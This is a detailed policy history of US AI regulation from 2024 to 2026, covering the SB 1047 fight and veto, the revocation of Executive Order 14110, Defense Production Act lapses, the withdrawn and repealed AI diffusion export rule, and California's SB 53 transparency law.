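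The threat to startups looks exaggerated. According to The American Prospect, the $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any known model at the time. The bill also applied to anyone doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided it just by moving its headquarters. The complaint about vague language was stronger. The definition of critical harm ended with "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and courts would have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable. Supporters replied that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under negligence law.

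Critics also thought the bill threatened open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta's Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, suggested that it would kill them, because a company might stop releasing its weights if it could be liable for what strangers did with them. The bill partly addressed this concern. It did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and a company that spent enough on modifying a model took on the duties itself. But the original developer still had to plan for cheaper modifications, and it is hard to safeguard a model once other people have the weights. The concern was therefore reasonable for a company that planned to release the weights of a very large model.

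Some academics, including Stanford's Andrew Ng, wanted the law to target harmful uses of AI, such as deepfake pornography, instead of the models. Anthropic's July letter contains a good reply. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so the developer has some responsibility for how other people use the model.

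Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies", Pluribus News reported. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk, whose AI company the bill might have covered. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it. Anthropic thought that serious misuse might become possible within one to three years. Even someone unsure about these forecasts could have used the protocols and incident reports to see what developers' own tests found.

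Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024). Many opponents wanted Congress to handle the issue. Anthropic agreed that national security risks might in theory belong at the federal level but doubted that Congress would act in time.

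Few of these arguments were about disclosure. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about the whistleblower protections, even in their long letters to lawmakers. Wiener argued that the bill mostly held companies to safety commitments they had already made voluntarily. Some companies may have objected because the bill would have made those commitments binding.

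### Lobbying and polls

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023 (CalMatters, 2024). Very little of this can have gone toward SB 1047, because Google paid $9.75 million of it to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make technology companies fund journalism. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google lobbied on more than 30 bills. Wiener said that Google's lobbying on his bill was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place more online. Amazon spent over $918,000 in the same quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, also across many issues.

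OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 in 2024, its first year of lobbying California officials, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator each hired a lobbyist with ties to Newsom. It also calculated that three congressional opponents of the bill, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies and investors. That figure includes donations from employees, and all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so it is weak evidence that money determined their position.

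Polls on the bill gave opposite results depending on who wrote the question. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) polled 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. After hearing that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" and that companies might leave the state, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The question did not mention the $100 million threshold or any argument in the bill's favour.

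By contrast, polls by the bill's sponsors found majority support. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which found 77% support. Its question described safety tests that could prevent attacks on the power grid or the creation of biological weapons, and gave no opposing argument. Another co-sponsor published Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which found that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

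The fairest wording came from a joint poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, and Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of the bill. Their question listed the protocols, audits, new board and lawsuits, then gave arguments from both sides. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When the pollsters named prominent people on each side, support fell to 48% and opposition rose to 33%. Most voters probably favoured the bill once someone explained it, but these polls do not show that many cared enough to punish a governor for a veto.

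### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The final text partly supports his objection. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold but could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train.

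He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is weaker, because a model that answers simple questions in a chat app may also be able to help someone design a weapon, and its developer cannot know in advance which users will try.

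Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and were based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in solving it. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener's reply that Newsom, in his veto message, faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

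Newsom did not object specifically to disclosure. He did not mention the audits, compliance statements, incident reports or customer records, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". His complaint about "stringent standards" might have included these requirements, but he did not say so. His criticism of compute thresholds would apply equally to a disclosure-only law with the same thresholds. The disclosure requirements failed with the rest of the bill because a California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise sign or veto a bill as a whole.

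Lawmakers had until November 30 to override the veto but did not. An override required two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. Newsom had promised to work with the legislature, federal partners and outside experts on a replacement. He recruited a group that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, to help develop "workable guardrails". The group's work led to the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and later that year Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that focused on transparency.

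## January 2025: the executive order is revoked

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Its reporting requirements ended with the rest of the order, as California's disclosure requirements had failed with the rest of SB 1047 the previous September. But most of the legal authority for requiring reports from developers came from the Defense Production Act, which remained in force.

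### Orders 14148 and 14179

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. Biden's Order 14110 is item (ggg), the 59th of the 78, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but AI appears in the document only in the title of Biden's order.

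The list left in place two orders on AI that Biden had signed in January 2025, one on building AI data centres and one on cybersecurity, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Trump revoked the data centre order that July, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

Order 14148 gave agencies little guidance on what to do with work they had begun under the revoked orders. They had to end diversity programmes immediately. The directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council were to review everything else and "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate.

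Three days later Trump signed a second order, which dealt only with AI. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to identify any agency actions under Order 14110 that might obstruct that policy. Agencies would then suspend or revise those actions if necessary, according to the summary in *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) that it was unclear how much of the work already under way had to stop.

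### The reasons for revoking it

The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, arguing that Biden's order stifled AI innovation, MeriTalk reported. Trump added a political objection in his January 23 order, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), writing that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

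These criticisms were aimed at a very long order as a whole, and they fit the reporting duties badly. In the fifteen months the order was in force, Commerce used it only to require some developers to answer one questionnaire. BIS estimated that even the proposed quarterly reports would have taken all companies together only as much work as two or three full-time jobs. Questions about the theft of model weights or help with biological weapons also have little to do with ideological bias. A critic could more reasonably have objected that the reports would give officials the means to regulate AI later, and that companies would start to slow down in anticipation. Neither of Trump's January orders includes that argument or mentions the reports.

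Those who regretted the revocation also tended to defend the order as a whole. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that agencies had put significant time into guidance on adopting AI while protecting people's rights and safety. She added that this work was largely in line with Trump's priorities from his first term. Her point is fair, but it concerns government use of AI, not whether companies should have to report to Commerce.

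The best argument for the reports was the national security one that the Bureau of Industry and Security had made before the election. Trump's January 23 order lists national security as one of the purposes of AI dominance, but his administration never explained publicly why it would be better off without the information.

### What ended and what survived

The revocation cancelled instructions, but it could not cancel a statute, and it left older executive orders alone.

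| Part of the reporting scheme | Where it came from | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners | Order 14110 | Ended |
| Power to demand information from companies | Section 705 of the DPA | None |
| Commerce's authority to use that power | Order 13603 (2012) | None |
| Instruction to write identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Order 13984 (2021) | None |
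| Instruction and authority to require reports on foreign customers' training runs | Order 14110 | Ended |
| National emergency over cyberattacks | Order 13694 (2015) | None |

Order 13603, which delegated the DPA's powers to the departments, is not among the 78 items. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) still treated the order's delegations as current in August 2026, although its examples concern loans and purchases, not surveys. Order 14148 also contains a standard clause preserving any authority the law gives an agency.

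BIS could therefore still have legally sent AI developers a second survey on January 21, but there is no sign that it did. The president can fire the commerce secretary, who was unlikely to revive a policy the president had just cancelled, so revoking the order was enough to end the reports in practice.

The cloud reports had a weaker legal basis. They relied on emergency powers that belong to the president, which Order 14110 had delegated to Commerce to track foreign training runs. Commerce lost that authority when the order was revoked. It kept its authority over identity checks, because Trump's 2021 order had granted it separately. The emergency behind both orders also continued. Biden's order had amended the 2015 declaration of that emergency, so Trump had to notify Congress of the revocation. In a letter of March 17, 2025, he told the Speaker of the House that the emergency "remains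 in effect" (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

### The Defense Production Act keeps expiring

Section 705 is not among the four sections of the DPA that Congress has exempted from the act's expiry date, so it lapsed with most of the act on September 30, 2025. The lapse ended when Trump signed a government funding law on November 12 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025).

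That law extended the act only to January 30, 2026. In December 2025 Congress moved the date to September 30, 2026, through the annual defense bill. Another funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then extended the act by ten weeks, to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it four weeks before the September deadline, so the act did not lapse again.

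By contrast, the two renewals before 2025 lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service. A pending bill would return to that pattern by extending the act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Congress attached the recent short extensions to stopgap funding laws, along with extensions of dozens of other expiring programmes. Given the committee's vote, their length probably doesn't reflect hostility to the act.

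Even so, the gap in 2025 would have caused trouble for a standing AI reporting rule. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not award new contracts that suppliers had to put ahead of other work while the act had lapsed, though they could arguably still place priority orders under some such contracts awarded earlier. By the same logic, BIS could not have issued a new mandatory survey. If Commerce had finished the quarterly rule as drafted, one notice would have been due on October 15, 2025, during the lapse, and companies would have had good reason to doubt that they had to send it.

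### The two proposed rules after January 2025

Commerce never finalized either proposed rule, but it does not appear to have formally withdrawn them. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the cloud rule as proposed but not final, based on a text collected in March 2025.

Agencies announce planned rules in the Unified Agenda, a government-wide list published twice a year. The Trump administration released its first edition on September 4, 2025. The agenda also shows which rules agencies have dropped since the previous edition, including ones the Biden administration was working on in late 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025). It is not clear whether Commerce marked either AI proposal as dropped.

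Under its new leadership, BIS still planned to keep other reporting requirements. Its part of the agenda included a final version of a January 2025 interim rule on advanced chips, which had required companies to report on certain higher-risk customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That rule did not depend on Order 14110 because it was part of the export controls, which have their own statute.

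The two AI proposals are effectively dormant. A proposed rule does not expire, so in theory Commerce could resume work on either one, but it would have to rewrite much of the reasoning. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the quarterly reporting proposal rested principally on Order 14110 and the DPA. Only the DPA is left. The industry has also changed since 2024, the period on which BIS based its estimate of how many companies the rule would cover. A court would probably expect the agency to ask for comments again before relying on a record that old.

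The cloud proposal would be easier to save in part. Commerce could drop the section on AI training and finish the identity checks under the 2021 order. The department would know more about who was renting American servers, but providers would not have to report what foreign customers were training on them.

### What the government could still learn in 2025

Regular reporting had not begun when Trump revoked the order. As far as the public record shows, BIS had sent AI developers a single survey, in January 2024, and the answers were almost a year old by the time he took office. Neither of his January orders told BIS to discard the answers, but these could provide little information about models that companies built later.

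The government lost the prospect of requesting reports from developers again. Officials no longer had a routine way to find out which companies were planning very large training runs, where the biggest computing clusters were, or how well developers protected their model weights. They also had no general right to see red-team results, which for some models may be the only evidence of a dangerous ability before release.

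The federal government still had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that became CAISI in June 2025, had signed them in 2024 to help the government "access and assess the companies' latest AI models", in MeriTalk's words. The revocation did not cancel the agreements, since they were only between the institute and the companies, but it made the institute's position less certain. A national security memorandum from Biden had made the institute the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and Order 14148 put all of Biden's national security memoranda under a 45-day review.

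Officials could learn more about what a model can do from the agreements than they would have from the reports. In its survey, BIS asked companies to describe their own tests, and it had no means of checking the answers. Government testers with access to a model can find out for themselves whether it will help with a cyberattack.

On most other subjects the agreements were a poor substitute. The first ones covered two companies, and any developer could decline to sign. Testing a finished model also reveals little about a company's next training run or the security of its data centres, and nothing about clusters owned by companies that don't build models. Officials were therefore likely to learn most about the developers already willing to cooperate.

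### Could a new order bring the duties back?

Because the underlying powers survived, a president could restore at least the survey with little more than a signature. In 2023 and 2024, BIS took 88 days to go from the executive order to a mandatory survey, and gave companies another 30 to answer. At the same pace, an order signed on March 1 would produce a survey on May 28, with answers due by June 27. BIS wouldn't need a new order, though, because the commerce secretary could use the authority that Order 13603 already provides.

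The DPA would have to be in force when BIS ran a new survey, and Congress has recently extended it for only months at a time. Like the 2024 survey, a new one would reach only the companies that BIS knew to ask, and it would collect their answers only once.

A standing duty to report would require a finished Commerce regulation, not just an executive order. Commerce failed to finish one in the fifteen months that Order 14110 was in force. The cloud reports would require a new order, because Commerce has lost the authority to require them, and cloud companies would not have to report anything until a rule took effect. Reviving section 4.2 word for word would therefore bring back one questionnaire fairly quickly, along with instructions to start writing rules. The next president could cancel those instructions as easily as Trump did.

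## 2025 to 2026: how the AI diffusion rule was withdrawn

A week before President Biden left office, Commerce issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. It was an interim final rule, so it had the force of law, unlike the department's two proposals on AI reporting. It was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it remained valid when Trump revoked Order 14110. Commerce never enforced it. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the department announced in a press release that it would not apply the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

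### What the rule controlled

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for a few provisions, according to BIS's web page for exporters, *Advanced Compute Resources*.

The United States had been tightening its limits on sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The diffusion rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It then relaxed the requirement for some buyers depending on where they were. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 exempt allies, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. About 120 other countries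 faced caps on the chips they could import, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy them at all. The requirement still applied after a chip left the United States. A company in Malaysia would have needed authorisation to resell its chips to a buyer in Thailand, or even to another company in Malaysia.

Commerce also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers do not release the weights to the public. Without this control, a company could train a model in the United States and then send it as a file to a country that was not allowed to buy the chips. Under the rule, companies were to treat some training of these models as a warning sign and check whether anyone would need a licence to export the resulting weights.

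Data centre operators could apply to become "validated end users". BIS would vet them once, and they could then import chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule also set security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### What companies would have had to report

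Reporting was a small part of the rule. The Government Accountability Office lists it among the requirements that Commerce later suspended, but BIS would have got much of its information from licence applications. Exporters would have had to apply before shipping chips that no exception covered, and developers before sending controlled model weights abroad, so how often a company contacted BIS would have depended largely on how much it exported.

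Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have learned a good deal about who was buying American chips and where they planned to use them, but much less about American developers. A company that trained a model in the United States and kept the weights there would not have needed a license for it, however dangerous the model was. The rule therefore could not have replaced the quarterly reports that BIS had proposed in September 2024.

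A separate interim final rule, which BIS published one day after the diffusion rule, did create a regular reporting duty. Under Part 743 of the export regulations, foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, must report every quarter on the advanced AI chips they make for certain designers. The foundry must name the designer, describe the chips, state how many it sold and attach a form showing how it vetted the customer. The first report was due on May 31, 2025, and later ones are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

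The foundry reporting requirement was still in the regulations in March 2026, and the Trump administration planned to keep it. The same bureau had issued it and the diffusion rule in the same week, under the same export control system and with the same type of legal instrument, so the instrument cannot explain why Commerce kept one and abandoned the other. The burden on American companies is a more likely explanation. The foundry requirement means paperwork for a few large manufacturers, whereas the diffusion rule would have limited chip sales to most of the world.

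### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS wrote in its summary of the rule that the controls were "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and that the exceptions would make it easier to export chips to places that raised no such concerns. The main argument for applying the controls worldwide is that chips are easy to resell. If only exports to China need a licence, a Chinese company can buy chips through an intermediary in another country.

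Later events suggest that this worry was justified. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that some of the AI chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China. In November 2026, the Trump administration itself named five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. But it required new licences only for those five, so its decision supports the worry about diversion more than it supports requiring licences for 120 countries.

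Industry and American allies protested against the rule's effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip makers stood to lose sales. Gayed's investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), points out that cloud companies faced limits on how much of their own computing power they could install outside the closest allies. The capped countries included some in Europe, whose governments had reason to resent being ranked below their neighbours. Gayed also argues that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. If so, it would have weakened American control over AI hardware in the long run.

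The objection about allies is strong, because capping chip exports to a friendly country is certain to do harm and prevents diversion only if chips would otherwise have been diverted from there. None of these objections was about reporting. Commerce could have dropped the caps and kept whatever reports it found useful, but it set the whole rule aside.

### The press release of May 2025

Commerce published its press release as a PDF dated May 12, 2025 and a web page dated May 13. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told enforcement staff not to apply them. It also promised to publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement.

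Commerce wrote on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission of the rule, but wrote in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. An agency can use a press release to announce that it is starting to repeal a regulation, but it can't repeal one that way. Commerce later told GAO that it had only started the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Withdrawing the rule this way caused confusion about an older restriction. Since November 2023, BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to any company based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, even if the company planned to use the chips elsewhere. The diffusion rule changed the same part of the regulations, so when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, exporters were unsure whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a place like Singapore still needed a licence.

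BIS took a year to settle the question. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance that the 2023 licensing requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reported BIS's position that its non-enforcement policy did not cover sales to these companies, because the requirement predated the diffusion rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. A formal repeal in 2025 would probably have avoided the problem, since Commerce would have had to write out the text that remained in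 force.

### The replacement that Commerce pulled

In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, Commerce planned to rescind only "portions" of the diffusion rule and to issue a "more streamlined framework" for exporting AI technology. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

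Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft rule would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. The diffusion rule's licence requirement had been just as broad. An administration official told reporters that the text was only a draft and discussions had been preliminary. The budget office's website gave no reason for the withdrawal.

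Ten months after the press release, Commerce had neither repealed the old rule nor settled on a new one. Its draft suggests that some officials still saw a use for worldwide licences, even though the department had publicly condemned the rule that introduced them.

### What the Government Accountability Office decided

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked GAO whether the press release was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in decision B-337935.

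GAO looked separately at the two things Commerce had announced. It found that the planned repeal was not yet final because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal a regulation. Congress therefore had no repeal to review, and the diffusion rule remained legally in force.

The non-enforcement policy was different because it was already complete. Commerce had ordered its staff not to enforce the rule, without asking for comments or describing the order as a draft. The order applied to every company the rule covered and concerned future conduct, as the legal definition of a rule requires. The act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures unless they substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO concluded that this policy did, because it suspended licensing and reporting requirements for companies. It compared the case to one from January 2026, in which a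 regulator had used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement for credit unions.

Commerce's first of two main counterarguments was that the press release was not a final action. It relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 case in which a federal appeals court held that an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when a company can sue an agency, not what the agency must send to Congress.

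Commerce also argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited earlier GAO decisions on immigration policy, including one about a Justice Department order to prosecute everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO had found that the order was not subject to review because it did not change immigrants' legal rights or obligations.

This second argument has some force. The text of the diffusion rule did not change, and agencies routinely decide which violations to pursue. But Commerce had promised to ignore every violation rather than choose among them. GAO also cited Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy changed nothing for companies.

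The decision had little practical effect. GAO advises Congress on the law but cannot make Commerce enforce a rule. Congress could have voted to cancel the non-enforcement policy, but Trump could have vetoed the resolution. Even without a veto, Commerce could have kept treating the rule as a low priority. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. A company that ignored the rule risked Commerce later deciding to enforce it.

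### The repeal and the new limits on remote access

Commerce repealed the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the press release. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and confirms that Commerce never enforced them. Gayed gives its Federal Register citation as 91 FR 74970. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, the control on model weights and the scheme for validated data centres. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

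BIS (2026) did not mention the repeal in its announcement. It described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for a bureau to describe its own regulation. Commerce issued the rule without first asking for comments, citing its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It could presumably have repealed the diffusion rule the same way in May 2025, so the delay probably had more to do with the lack of an agreed replacement than with legal procedure.

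Most of the new rule concerns companies that rent computing power they are not allowed to buy. In 2009 and 2014, BIS had concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally train models on American chips in a data centre in another country.

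Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For H100s (989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers), the threshold works out at

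$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ chips.}$$

At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. The threshold is about 130 times lower than the cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order. BIS added together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so operators could not avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer's work between several sites. Computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

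A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get the licence it needs to continue. One that takes them on later must also apply, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

These checks and applications could give the government some of the information about foreign customers that Commerce sought in its January 2024 cloud proposal. The new rule covers fewer nationalities and does not require a report on each training run. It also appears to leave out Chinese companies that rent servers inside the United States, because the chips in those servers are never exported. But it is in force, and a company that breaks it may lose access to American chips.

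### Reports in exchange for an exemption

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt "provided certain reporting requirements are met". According to Morrison Foerster, the company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file the reports. Gayed writes that section 743.10 of the export regulations requires them monthly, starting on December 1, 2026.

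Suppose a manufacturer sells AI servers to two data centres in Singapore, one owned by an American cloud company and the other by a local firm. It needs a licence to sell to the local firm. It can ship to the American company without one, but must report to BIS. American cloud companies therefore have an advantage over local competitors, and a strong interest in making sure their suppliers file the reports.

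BIS should be able to see from the reports where American companies are adding computing capacity in the five countries. It is unlikely to learn much about the models that run on it, because a chip supplier usually doesn't know what its customer is training. Unlike the 2024 survey of developers, the reports do not depend on the Defense Production Act, so the Act's expiry would not end them.

Companies also have more reason to accept these reports than they had to accept the earlier proposals, which offered them nothing in return. An exporter can apply for a licence instead, but many will prefer a monthly report to waiting for permission. The reporting duty exists only because exports to the five countries need licences, so if Commerce removed a country from the list, the reports on it would end too. Comments on the rule are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS can still change the reporting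 terms after that. The new rule is also an interim final rule, like the one Commerce declined to enforce for eighteen months.

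## 2025 to 2026: narrower transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Commerce was abandoning its diffusion rule, three states passed laws that require AI developers to disclose some of what the federal government no longer asked for. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed in December 2025 and July 2026, and both of their laws now use much of California's wording. None of the three laws now requires developers to take reasonable care that a model does not cause a disaster, the duty behind most of the fight over SB 1047.

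### The expert report behind SB 53

Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the expert group that Newsom had recruited after his veto. The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. The report covers public transparency, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection, and adverse event reporting, in which companies tell the government when something goes wrong.

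The group endorsed no particular bill. Its main idea was "trust, but verify": AI companies have most of the relevant expertise, so the law should trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, but government bodies should be able to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains this idea in more detail.

Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may expose the public to serious risks. Disclosure is meant to help by giving them evidence for later rules. Cuéllar also co-wrote this 2026 account, and another co-author now works at the California office that receives companies' reports, so the account is sympathetic to the approach.

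The argument is a good answer to Anthropic's 2024 complaint that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, because it does not require the state to know. But it depends on someone being able to verify, and SB 53 provides much less for verification than for disclosure.

### How SB 53 passed

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On July 9, three weeks after the final expert report, he announced he was expanding it. According to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report the most serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Wiener said this would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into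 law, and he had said the same of SB 1047.

Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Amendments on September 5 changed the recipient of incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency.

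The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on September 13, 2025, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The margin was almost the same as for SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

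Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, and most of its duties apply to an even smaller group of companies. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's text that smaller companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks too, but left that to future legislation. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so the removal of SB 1047's liability and safety requirements probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

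### Which companies it covers

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The law sets no minimum training cost, so a model stays covered as computing gets cheaper.

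Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This test protects startups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a new company could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models while having almost no revenue.

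Such a company would still have to publish basic facts about each model it released and report serious incidents. But SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that concealed a fatal incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

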